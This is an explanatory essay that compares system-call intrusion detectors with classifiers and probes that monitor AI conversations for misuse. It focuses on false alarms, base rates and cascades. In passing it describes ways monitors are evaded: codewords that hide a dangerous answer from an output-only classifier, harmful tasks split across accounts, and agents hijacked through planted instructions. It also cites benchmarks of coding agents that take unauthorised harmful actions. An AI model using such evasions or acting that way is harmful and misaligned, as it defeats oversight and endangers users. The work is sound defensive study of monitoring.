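# What system-call intrusion detection teaches about monitoring AI conversations for misuse

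## Two kinds of monitor that read sequences

Intrusion detection means noticing an attack on a computer system while it happens or soon afterwards. One branch began in 1996, when Stephanie Forrest's group at the University of New Mexico proposed watching the requests that a running program makes to its operating system, known as system calls, and raising an alarm when their order looks wrong. AI companies now monitor conversations with their models for signs that someone wants help in doing harm. In both cases, software reads a sequence of events and has to judge whether an attacker is behind it. System-call monitoring has thirty years of published experiments, evasions and redesigns, while conversation monitoring has only a few years of them. Whether the older record can help predict how conversation monitors will fail depends on how similar the two kinds of monitor are.

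### The trace of a running program

A program must go through the operating system to access the disk, the network or another program. Each request it makes, such as to open a file, read from it or send data, is a system call. A busy program may make several million system calls in a short time. The recorded sequence of these calls is the program's trace.

Server programs, which answer requests from other computers for things like mail or web pages, do a small number of jobs over and over, and each job follows much the same path through the code every time. They are attractive targets because they take input from strangers and often run with special privileges. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji explain in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* why a hijacking tends to show up in the trace. Some intruders insert their own code into the running program. The classic method is a buffer overflow,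 in which the attacker sends more data than the program has set aside room for, and the excess overwrites part of its memory. Other intruders push the program down a path in its existing code that ordinary use rarely reaches. Either way, the program starts making calls in an unusual order. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password does neither, and Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) admitted at the outset, in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, that such an intruder would be hard to catch.

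Take an invented file server, whose trace on an ordinary day reads as follows (*accept* takes an incoming connection):

`accept, open, read, write, close, accept, open, read, read, write, close`

A detector with a window of three calls reads calls 1 to 3, then 2 to 4, then 3 to 5, and so on until it reaches the end. That makes nine windows. Two of them are repeats, which leaves seven different patterns, and these seven are the detector's entire record of normal behaviour. The next day the server produces this:

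`accept, open, read, execve, write, close`

The call *execve* asks the operating system to run another program, which this server has never done before. Only the first of the four windows in the new trace (*accept, open, read*) is on record. The other three contain *execve*, so they mismatch. One unfamiliar call causes a mismatch in every window that contains it, so attacks tend to appear as clumps of mismatches. Forrest and colleagues therefore had their system raise an alarm only when the number of mismatches in a recent stretch of the trace passed a limit.

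The 1996 method was slightly looser than the invented one. Instead of whole windows, it stored pairs of calls, such as *open* followed two places later by *write*, and counted how many pairs in a new trace were missing from the store. In a worked example by Forrest and colleagues, changing one call in a trace of eight produced 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%. The method kept only the calls and their order, ignoring file names, amounts of data and timing, so opening a harmless file and opening the password file counted as the same event. The aim was to see how well such a simple scheme would work, and the first experiments, with the standard Unix mail and printing programs, were encouraging.

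### Monitors that read conversations

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor as a second system that reads the interaction between a user and an AI model and flags anything harmful. They define a monitor by which part of the trace it sees, at which messages it gives a judgement, and how it turns what it sees into a suspicion score. The trace consists of messages and, when the AI model works as an agent, its tool calls, such as sending an email or running code, and their results. In their experiments, the score runs from 1 to 10, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first message whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

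A conversation-level monitor judges the conversation as a whole. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) frames the task as estimating, from all the turns, the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model into giving help its safeguards should have withheld. A monitor can also make this estimate after each turn and raise an alarm before the conversation ends.

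Published monitors differ in how much they read: a single message, a prompt and its answer, a whole conversation, or an account's whole history.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the model's output, each without the other's text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers exploited this gap by getting the model to write answers in which harmless words stood for dangerous ones. Such an answer looks innocent unless it is read with the prompt that set up the code. The replacement, an "exchange classifier", reads the answer as the model writes it, together with the prompt and the surrounding conversation. In tests by hired attackers, it roughly halved the rate of serious breaches per attempt and used about 50% more computation. The reduction is only a loose estimate,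 because the attackers found just two such breaches against the new classifier.

For the step from one message to a whole conversation there is a cleaner comparison in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), because the detector stayed the same and only its input changed. Judging each user message alone, the detector wrongly flagged 51% of harmless conversations and missed 6% of harmful ones. With the user's earlier messages added, those figures fell to 22% and 4%. Context helped mainly by clearing innocent people, which is perhaps not what one would expect. (A monitor that flags more than a fifth of harmless conversations would still be no use in a public service.)

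Even a monitor that reads a whole conversation can miss a split request, a harmful task divided into parts that each look harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, retell a case from a published threat report, in which people applying for remote jobs under false identities used language models at each stage of recruitment. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as honest applicants do every day. The fraud shows only when the requests are read together, and they may be in conversations weeks apart. Brown and colleagues therefore argue for stateful monitoring, which keeps a record of earlier events and uses it to judge later ones. Their defender keeps a buffer of an account's past queries and answers and blocks the account once the accumulated evidence points to misuse.

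That works only while the account stays the same. Attackers can switch accounts, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists among its threats a user who combines permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. Some requests also reach OpenAI through an interface that attaches no lasting identifier to a conversation, so the company's monitor for misaligned model behaviour (a separate system from its misuse monitor) cannot join them into one trace.

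Seeing more of a sequence doesn't always help a monitor. Pramod and colleagues point to research on monitoring AI agents that may themselves be untrustworthy, where monitors often did better when they saw less. A long trace contains more evidence, but the extra text can make that evidence easier to miss.

### Anomaly detection and signature detection

Intrusion detectors follow two basic designs. Anomaly detection learns what is normal and raises an alarm at departures from it. Signature detection looks for known bad patterns, as an antivirus program looks for fragments of known viruses. (Older papers often call signature detection "misuse detection", a confusing name now that misuse usually means harmful use of an AI model.)

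A signature detector misses any attack that nobody has written a signature for. An anomaly detector can catch a new attack, but it also flags events that are merely unusual. The system-call detector of Forrest and colleagues flagged mail-forwarding loops, failed print jobs and misconfigured machines. The researchers reasonably counted this as a benefit, since an administrator would want to know about those problems too, but it is less clear who would want to know about every unusual AI conversation.

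Developers build most published conversation monitors from descriptions of harm, so these monitors are not anomaly detectors in the 1996 sense. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the company writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with, and generates artificial training examples from it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a set of Claude models, some specially trained and others only prompted, that each check for a particular type of policy violation. OpenAI uses a reasoning model to sort responses into a taxonomy of threats. Publicly downloadable guard models such as Llama Guard take a policy as input and output "safe" or "unsafe".

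All of this is much closer to signature detection, except that a language model, unlike a fixed pattern, can apply a rule to cases that the rule's author never thought of. The old weakness remains in a milder form. Pramod and colleagues note that nobody can know the full set of harmful intents in advance, so every written specification of harm is incomplete. Because today's conversation monitors are closer to signature detection, the 1996 results on learning normal behaviour have no direct counterpart in them. Both kinds of monitor still read a sequence, and both require choosing how much of it to read at once and where to set the threshold.

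### Counting alarms

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are real attacks. The counts are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one, 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real attacks, 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, 90 out of 189, or about 48%. Axelsson calls precision the "Bayesian detection rate" in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Precision falls as attacks get rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

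Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, can be very misleading. One classifier in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* flagged every conversation and still scored 63%, because 63% of the test conversations were harmful, a higher share than in any real service's traffic.

The threshold is the score at which the alarm goes off. Lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users, so choosing it means weighing missed attacks against false alarms. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, as a "safety margin". Pramod and colleagues allow a false-positive rate of up to 10% when they report detection rates, whereas Cunningham and colleagues tuned their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of the exchanges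 in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. These limits differ a hundredfold, so detection rates measured under them are not comparable.

A cascade eases the trade-off. A detector that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more, so a false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues built one version that sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

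Comparing such numbers also requires checking what each dataset counts as an attack. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* points out that some datasets label a conversation as a jailbreak if the user attempted one, while others do so only if the model complied. The same monitor can have quite different false-positive rates under the two labels.

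### How far the likeness goes

| | System-call detector | Conversation monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it watches | The order of one program's requests to the operating system | Messages between a person and an AI model, the model's use of tools, sometimes an account's history |
| What counts as normal | Patterns on record from ordinary runs of the same program | In most systems, whatever falls outside a description of harm |
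| What the attacker controls | The program's input and, after a break-in, some of the calls it makes | The wording, order and spacing of the user's messages, and the choice of account |
| What an alarm triggers | A delay, or a block on the suspicious call | A blocked answer, a switch to a weaker model, or measures against the account |

The two kinds of monitor are more alike than the row on the attacker's control suggests. Forrest and colleagues chose to watch what a program does instead of the input it receives. They reasoned that only running code causes damage and that behaviour is harder to forge than data. Conversation monitoring has moved in the same direction. Cunningham and colleagues went from reading the prompt alone to reading the answer together with the prompt, and Pramod and colleagues argue for judging the agent's actions, wherever the harmful instruction came from. Still,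 a chatbot user writes half of the trace, in plain language, without having to break into anything first.

The two kinds of monitor also react to alarms in some similar ways. The New Mexico group built a Linux extension called pH that used a graduated response, slowing a program more as suspicion grew. An isolated anomaly caused an imperceptible delay, while a cluster could delay the program for hours or days. Sana Security's commercial product Primary Response simply blocked unusual calls that touched the file system. Among conversation monitors, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an alarm that sends the request to a less capable model. With the voice models in OpenAI's *GPT-Live*, the system can steer the reply, interrupt it or play a spoken safety message. OpenAI can also act against whole accounts, with measures ranging from extra monitoring to a ban.

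The two kinds of monitor differ more fundamentally in what they watch. A server program repeats a few tasks, whereas people talk about anything. Before 1996 most anomaly detectors profiled human users, and critics faulted them for false alarms because, as Forrest and colleagues put it, "user behavior is erratic". The system-call method moved from users to programs because it needed something that stays stable in normal use and changes under attack. Conversation monitors have gone back to watching people, which is possible only because they use a description of harm instead of a profile of normal behaviour.

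System calls also have fixed meanings, unlike words. The call *open* opens a file in every program on the machine, whereas someone making a live vaccine and someone making a weapon may ask about growing a pathogen in exactly the same words. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A fixed meaning does not settle the purpose either, since a program may open the password file for good reasons or bad ones. But the system-call detector never had to interpret an event before comparing it with its records, while a conversation monitor has to interpret everything and can be wrong each time.

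Unlike a mail server under attack, an AI model can refuse a request because its developer trained it to, so the monitor is one of at least two barriers. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes how software developers can tell which barrier stopped a request. A block by a classifier and a refusal by the model are both labelled "refusal", but a further field names the classifier responsible. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request. A monitor's detection rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how often harmful help reaches a user, because the attacks that matter most for monitoring are those that have already got past the model.

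Refusals also complicate the counting. When someone asks for something terrible and the model declines, the conversation contains an attempt but no harm, and it is not obvious whether an alarm is a success or a false positive. Pramod and colleagues included 1,644 such refusals in their benchmark as controls.

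## Theory: why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

When attacks are rare enough, a monitor can catch nearly all of them, wrongly flag very little harmless activity, and still raise alarms that are nearly all false. This is because even a small fraction of the harmless activity can far outnumber the attacks. The same is true of both system-call detectors and AI conversation monitors.

### Precision from Bayes' theorem

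Take a large number of cases, *N*. Call the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*. There are *N × b* attacks, and a share *d* of them raise an alarm, which makes *N × b × d* true alarms. The other *N × (1 − b)* cases are harmless, and a share *f* of them raise an alarm too. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives precision, and *N* cancels out:

`precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)`

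This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning a conditional probability round. A laboratory test measures the probability of an alarm given an attack, whereas the person who receives an alarm needs the probability of an attack given the alarm. The same relation is easier to use as a ratio:

`true alarms / false alarms = b / (1 − b) × d / f`

Here *b / (1 − b)* describes the traffic and *d / f* describes the detector. If one case in 100,000 is an attack, *d / f* must be about 100,000 for half the alarms to be real. Raising the detection rate *d* from 90% to 100% increases *d / f* by only a ninth, while cutting the false-positive rate *f* to a tenth of its value increases it tenfold.

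*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) introduces the problem with a medical example. A test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it, because healthy people who test positive outnumber the sick by about a hundred to one. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

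### Axelsson's computer site

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations, a few Unix servers, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who probably has other duties. The site logs about 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two attempted intrusions occur each day, and each affects ten records. Axelsson took the ten-record estimate from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in system logs. The base rate is therefore 20 records in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. The detector judges ten records at a time, so it makes 100,000 judgements a day, two of which concern an intrusion.

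| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if it detects every intrusion | Precision if it detects 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |

Axelsson wanted at least half the alarms to be real, which requires a false-positive rate of around 1 in 100,000. Nobody had studied how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. Research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false, so his requirement was, if anything, too lenient. Burglars have long exploited this weakness by preferring to tackle electronic alarms during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

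By contrast, when no alarm sounds at this site, the chance that nothing is wrong exceeds 99.99%. This is mostly because attacks are rare. A broken detector that never sounded an alarm would be right almost as often.

It was less clear whether any real detector could meet the requirement. In 1999 Axelsson doubted that even signature detection, which people thought the least prone to false alarms, could get its false-positive rate down to 1 in 100,000 and still catch more than half the intrusions. In a longer article in 2000, Axelsson compared the requirement with results from three studies, using the best figure wherever a study gave a range. Two anomaly detectors from a 1993 study by Helman and Liepins had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. An evaluation of signature detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency, supplied three results, of which one came close to the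 requirement and the other two were at least ten times worse. Two of the methods that Warrender and colleagues had tried on system-call traces also came close, and one of them, a rule-learning program called RIPPER, nearly met the requirement. With the weaker detectors, between one in ten and one in a thousand alarms would have been real.

Axelsson based the conclusion that anomaly detection "may have a long way to go" on Helman and Liepins's two detectors. That conclusion is a little hard to reconcile with the other system-call method that came close, a statistical model of sequences trained on normal traces. The system-call results were more encouraging than the article's conclusion suggests, although Axelsson warned that they depended on one way of selecting the data.

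The requirement also depends on guesses that Axelsson called subjective. With twenty intrusions a day instead of two, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would be enough. The requirement also depends on what counts as one case. At the original rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that judged each record separately would raise ten false alarms a day instead of one.

### A million conversations

Suppose, for illustration, that a chat service carries one million conversations, ten of which are misuse, and that its monitor catches 90% of the misuse.

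| False-positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 100,000 | 9 | 0.009% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 0.0009% | about 9 | 9 | 50% |

Pramod and colleagues allow a false-positive rate of at most 10% in their benchmark, and Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate must be 0.0009%, or about 1 in 110,000. This is nearly the same as Axelsson's figure because the two base rates are so close.

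The flag rate and the misuse rate also set an upper limit on precision, even when the detector's error rates are unknown. If a monitor flags 0.05% of conversations and only 0.001% are misuse, at most one flag in fifty can be correct.

Measurements on AI agents show the same collapse in precision, the share of alarms that are real. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over by planting instructions in material the agent reads. Given a hijacked session and a harmless one, one detector scored the hijacked session higher 88% of the time, a respectable result by the usual measure. Yet when 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision was only 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every true one. When 0.1% of sessions were hijacked, precision fell to 0.4%. The 88% is the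 same at any base rate, so readers can't see the problem in a paper that reports only this kind of figure. Language models acting as judges have the same problem. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested whether they can spot hidden intentions in other models' answers. It describes high precision as "an artefact of high prevalence" and reports that precision collapsed when the share of bad cases fell to 5%.

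A detector's false-positive rate depends partly on who its innocent users are, although the formula treats it as fixed. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. With hijackings still at 2% of sessions, precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them were hard. Similarly, a monitor for chemical weapons would raise more false alarms on a service used mostly by chemists than on one used mostly by novelists.

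Very low false-positive rates are hard to establish. Another detector in that study flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, with one attack in 100,000 sessions, precision would be about 0.2%. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs roughly 300,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

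### Checking the same conversation many times

Most monitors check a conversation more than once, and every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. With the classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues, a single flag is enough to stop the answer.

If each check has a false-positive rate of 0.05% and the checks are independent, a monitor that runs 40 checks on each conversation flags about 2% of harmless conversations at least once (1 − 0.9995^40). In the example, the number of falsely flagged conversations rises from 500 to nearly 20,000, and precision falls to about 0.05%, even if the extra checks catch all ten cases of misuse. A stateful monitor that ran 1,000 such checks over the life of each account would flag 39% of innocent users.

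In practice, the checks are not independent. A pharmacology student's twelfth message is usually about the same thing as the eleventh, and a monitor that rereads the whole conversation at each check processes the eleventh message again along with the twelfth. If all 40 verdicts were always identical, the monitor would flag only 0.05% of harmless conversations, the same as with a single check. The true rate lies between 0.05% and 2%.

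Correlation between checks leaves the total number of flags unchanged, at 20,000 for a million conversations of 40 checks each. Independent checks would spread those flags over about 19,800 conversations, while perfectly correlated checks would flag only 500 conversations, 40 times each. The correlated case is better for precision but much worse for the 500 users, who may well be flagged again the next week. Correlation also limits how much repeated checks improve detection. Two independent checks that each catch half of all attacks would catch 75% between them, but a monitor that misses a disguised attack in one message will probably miss it again in the next.

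*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how repeated checks can produce many false alarms. Its benchmark contains model-written runs of AI coding agents, averaging about 13 steps. In some runs, the agent does something harmful that its task did not authorise. One guard compared every step with 847 fixed text patterns and wrongly flagged 78% of the clean runs. If the steps were independent, a false-positive rate of 11% per step would be enough to produce that.

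One way to reduce false alarms is to require several neighbouring checks to agree. Cunningham and colleagues use a probe, a small classifier that scores every token (a word or part of a word) from the model's internal activations. They train it on averages over 16 tokens and use a running average in deployment, so one stray score does not block an answer. Forrest and colleagues' 1996 limit on recent mismatches served the same purpose.

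### Adding a second detector

A second detector could examine all the alarms from the earlier monitor, 500 false and 9 true. If it also flags 1% of the false alarms and 90% of the true ones, 5 false alarms and about 8 true ones remain, so precision rises from 1.8% to about 62%. The detection rate falls from 90% to 81%, because an attack now has to set off both detectors.

The second detector's 1% false-alarm rate has to hold for the harmless conversations that the first detector flagged, which are likely to be among the most suspicious-looking of the million. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary traffic might easily flag 30% of these, which would make precision only about 5%. A second stage raises precision only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first. An exact copy of the first detector would flag all the same conversations again and leave precision unchanged.

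Different kinds of detector seem to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with classifiers that read only the text. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's score with a text classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers. However, the researchers measured this agreement on jailbreak attempts, so the result is about which attacks each detector misses. It does not show whether the detectors also flag different innocent users, which precision depends on.

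In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which flagged roughly one in 110 of those. If nearly all of the traffic was harmless, the second stage removed about 99% of the false alarms, much as in the invented example. But the two stages together still flagged 0.05% of exchanges, so at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the system would need a third stage to reach a precision of 62%.

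Google DeepMind arranges its stages differently. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and passes the uncertain cases in between, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, on a measure that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, though the error bars are wide. Nothing double-checks the probe's most confident alarms, so any false alarms among them go uncorrected.

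Felicia and colleagues tested a similar design, a hybrid guard in which 847 text patterns settled every step on which they gave a confident verdict and a language model judged the rest. This saved about three quarters of the cost of the language model, but the hybrid wrongly flagged 44% of clean runs, compared with 5.6% for the language model alone.

### How rare is misuse?

Two benchmarks from 2026 address the base-rate problem but are built on the assumption that about 8% of cases are bad. In Felicia and colleagues' main test set, 639 of 7,935 runs (8.1%) are rogue, a rate they call realistic and "deliberately conservative". They calculate that at this rate, 60% of the language model's alarms would be real, compared with 8.9% for the text patterns, which is hardly better than picking runs at random.

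*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can tell from an agent's early, innocent-looking steps that the plan will end in something unethical. It assumes that 8% of cases are bad, based on the share of user queries that are malicious in two public collections of real chats. It acknowledges in a footnote that this is not the rate at which models themselves misbehave, only the nearest available substitute. In its worked example, a detector that catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of good ones has a precision of 44%.

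Both detectors do far worse when bad cases are rarer. Only the 8% row of this table comes from the two benchmarks, and the other rows follow from the formula.

| Share of bad cases | Precision of the language-model judge in Felicia and colleagues | Precision of the example detector in *PreAct-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| About 8% | 60% | 44% |
| 1% | 15% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.009% |

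Even the 60% precision is uncertain, because the judge's false-positive rate of 5.6% comes from only six false alarms in 108 clean runs. On a larger set, which the researchers consider artificially hard for it, the same judge wrongly flagged 36% of clean runs and caught only 62% of rogue ones. Those rates would give a precision of 13% at the same share of rogue runs.

The case for calling 8.1% conservative is also weak. Felicia and colleagues compare it with failure rates of 24% to 82%, but those come from benchmarks designed to make agents fail, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. For user misuse, 8% might be about right if that includes every abusive or obscene message. But the classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues flag so little traffic that 8% cannot be right for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons unless the classifiers miss more than 99% of it.

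The same problem affects estimates of how common misuse is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) examines estimates in which a language model labels a sample of content and the platform takes the share labelled as violations. When violations are rare, false positives cause most of the error. In the example of a million conversations, a labeller with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05% would mark 0.0509% of them as misuse, about 51 times the true share.

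A standard correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the measured share and divides by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. This works only if the platform knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If it believed the rate was 0.051% when it was actually 0.050%, the corrected share of misuse would be negative. A platform could therefore run a good monitor for years without knowing even roughly how common serious misuse is.

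### What to do when most alarms are false

A monitor with low precision can still be useful. The alarm in the example is probably false, but it raises the chance that a conversation is misuse from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 57. Whether to act on it depends on how much effort the action takes and how much harm it does if the alarm is false.

With 500 false alarms for 9 true ones, a response is worthwhile if stopping one case of misuse does more good than the same response does harm to about 56 innocent users. A second check by another classifier easily meets that standard, since the innocent users may never notice it. This is why Cunningham and colleagues could let the first stage of their cascade flag so much traffic. Banning 56 innocent people to stop one offender is much harder to defend. Axelsson's argument was also about a person who starts to ignore the alarms. Software doesn't do that,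 but the problem returns as soon as the alarms go to human analysts with limited time.

Some false alarms are closer to real violations than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* reports that the labeller's false positives, on review, were rarely harmless content and typically fell just short of breaking the rules. An alarm over such material has some use, though it hardly helps a user who stayed within the rules.

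Another reply is that a single base rate for a whole service hides large differences between groups of users. Suppose one group accounts for only 10,000 of the million conversations but five of the ten cases of misuse. With the same monitor and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, nearly half the alarms in that group would be real, compared with fewer than 1% in the rest. The service would then have reason to watch that group more closely or respond more firmly to its alarms.

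But a group with more misuse may also have more innocent people who look suspicious, such as biologists asking about pathogens. If the false-positive rate in the small group were ten times as high, at 0.5%, precision there would drop from nearly half to about 8%. An attacker can also leave the group if that only requires a new account.

A monitor can also wait for more evidence before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (INFORMS Journal on Computing, 2008) observes that hackers are so rare that a user flagged by even a good detector may still be more likely innocent than not. Acting on every alarm is then expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper treats the choice of how long to wait after an alarm as a series of decisions under uncertainty and derives the optimal waiting time mathematically. Because the optimal policy is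 hard to apply in many situations, the paper also offers a simpler "myopic" policy, which does not plan as far ahead. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than some common rules, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of alarms.

Waiting for a second alarm from the same user can greatly improve precision if alarms are independent. Suppose that each of the million conversations belongs to a different user, and that every user, including the ten misusers, returns and does the same thing again. One alarm gives a precision of 1.8%, but two give 97%, because a harmless user has only a one-in-four-million chance of setting off both. The gain is much smaller if alarms are correlated. If a harmless user whom the monitor has flagged once has a one-in-five chance of setting it off again, as a toxicologist might, two alarms give a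 precision of only 7.5%.

Waiting for another alarm also lets the user carry on. This may be acceptable when misuse builds up gradually, as with a request split into parts, because the second or third alarm may still come in time. Waiting helps little when a single answer does the damage.

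## Laboratory experiments on system-call detectors

The calculations so far used assumed detection and false-positive rates. Between 1996 and 2002, researchers at the University of New Mexico and Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure what system-call detectors catch and what they wrongly flag. They began with scripted runs of a few programs and moved on to programs in daily use.

### How stide works

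The New Mexico detector became known as stide, short for "sequence time-delay embedding". The 1996 version stored pairs of calls, but stide stores whole windows.

Stide keeps a separate table for each program, usually with windows six or ten calls long. As in the file-server example, it stores each different window from normal traces once, then looks up every window of a new trace. A window either matches a stored one or doesn't, regardless of how many of its calls are wrong or how often the stored window occurred in training. Stide counts the mismatches among the last 20 windows, which the researchers call the locality frame, and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold set anywhere from 1 to 20.

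Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, give a small example with a window of three calls. The normal trace is as follows (*mmap* makes a file available as part of the program's memory):

`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap`

It has five windows. The first and the last are identical, so the table holds four. In the new trace, the sixth call changes from *read* to *mmap*:

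`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, mmap, mmap`

For so short a trace, the running count here covers the last four windows instead of the last 20.

| Window in the new trace | On record? | Mismatches in the last four windows |
|---|---|---|
| open, read, mmap | Yes | 0 |
| read, mmap, mmap | Yes | 0 |
| mmap, mmap, open | Yes | 0 |
| mmap, open, mmap | No | 1 |
| open, mmap, mmap | No | 2 |

With a threshold of 2, the alarm goes off at the last window. With a threshold of 3 there is no alarm, and four familiar windows in a row would bring the count back to zero.

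In their own experiments, Hofmeyr and colleagues instead counted the places where each unfamiliar window differed from the most similar window in the table. Both unfamiliar windows in the example differ in one place out of three, so they are only slightly strange.

### Scripted tests

Forrest and colleagues started in 1996 with sendmail, the standard Unix mail program, which was complicated and had well-known security holes. They wrote 112 test messages that varied in length, content and destination, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls as sendmail handled them. The resulting table held only about 1,500 pairs of calls. In one run of 10,000 calls, almost every pattern had appeared by the 3,000th. The researchers had expected much more variety. The method depends on variety being low, because if a program did everything in normal use, nothing would look abnormal.

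They first checked traces from other programs against sendmail's table. Roughly 5% to 32% of the pairs in traces from programs such as a file lister and a mail reader were missing from the table. They then attacked sendmail and the printing program lpr with published attack scripts. Two years later, Hofmeyr and colleagues ran similar tests with whole windows of ten calls and added an attack on a file-transfer server.

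| Event | Mismatches in 1996 (pairs, window of 6) | Mismatches in 1998 (whole windows of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| sendmail made to write to a protected file | 4.1% | 25% |
| Buffer overflow in sendmail | 1.5–4.2% | 17–30% |
| Misuse of an old decoding feature in sendmail | 0.3% | 1–2% |
| lpr made to overwrite a file | 1.4% | 9% |
| Misconfigured file-transfer server | Not tested | 38% |
| Two failed attacks on sendmail | 0.4% and 1.7% | 22% and 33% |
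| Mail-forwarding loop (a fault, not an attack) | 1.8% | 10–18% |

The 1998 percentages are higher partly because the method changed, since one unfamiliar call can make all ten windows that contain it unfamiliar. In both years, everything the researchers tried produced some mismatches. The attack through the decoding feature produced the fewest, with only seven unfamiliar windows in one run.

These tests do not show how often the detector raises false alarms. While building sendmail's table, Forrest and colleagues kept sending normal messages and added every mismatch to the table, so those messages could not set off an alarm afterwards. Testing a conversation monitor on harmless conversations written for the purpose creates a similar problem, because the false-positive rate depends on what the writers thought to include, however good the monitor is.

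In the 1998 experiments, failed attacks were about as visible as successful ones, and Hofmeyr and colleagues wanted to catch them as a warning that somebody was trying to get in. A request that an AI model refuses might give the same kind of warning. The case for using it is, if anything, stronger in a conversation, because the whole request can be read even when it fails. But unlike a failed attack script, a refused request can have an innocent explanation, such as a clumsily worded question.

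### The same program at two universities

Hofmeyr and colleagues next traced lpr in everyday use, recording 2,766 print jobs on 77 computers over two weeks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 1,234 jobs on one computer over 13 weeks at New Mexico. With windows of ten calls, the MIT table grew to 876 entries and the New Mexico table to 569. Their script for exercising lpr had produced only 198 entries, so it must have missed most of the patterns that occur when people print.

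The two universities ran the same program on the same operating system, but with windows of six calls, their tables had only 141 sequences in common, or 29% of MIT's table and 40% of New Mexico's. The normal sequences evidently depended on the users and the local set-up as well as on the program.

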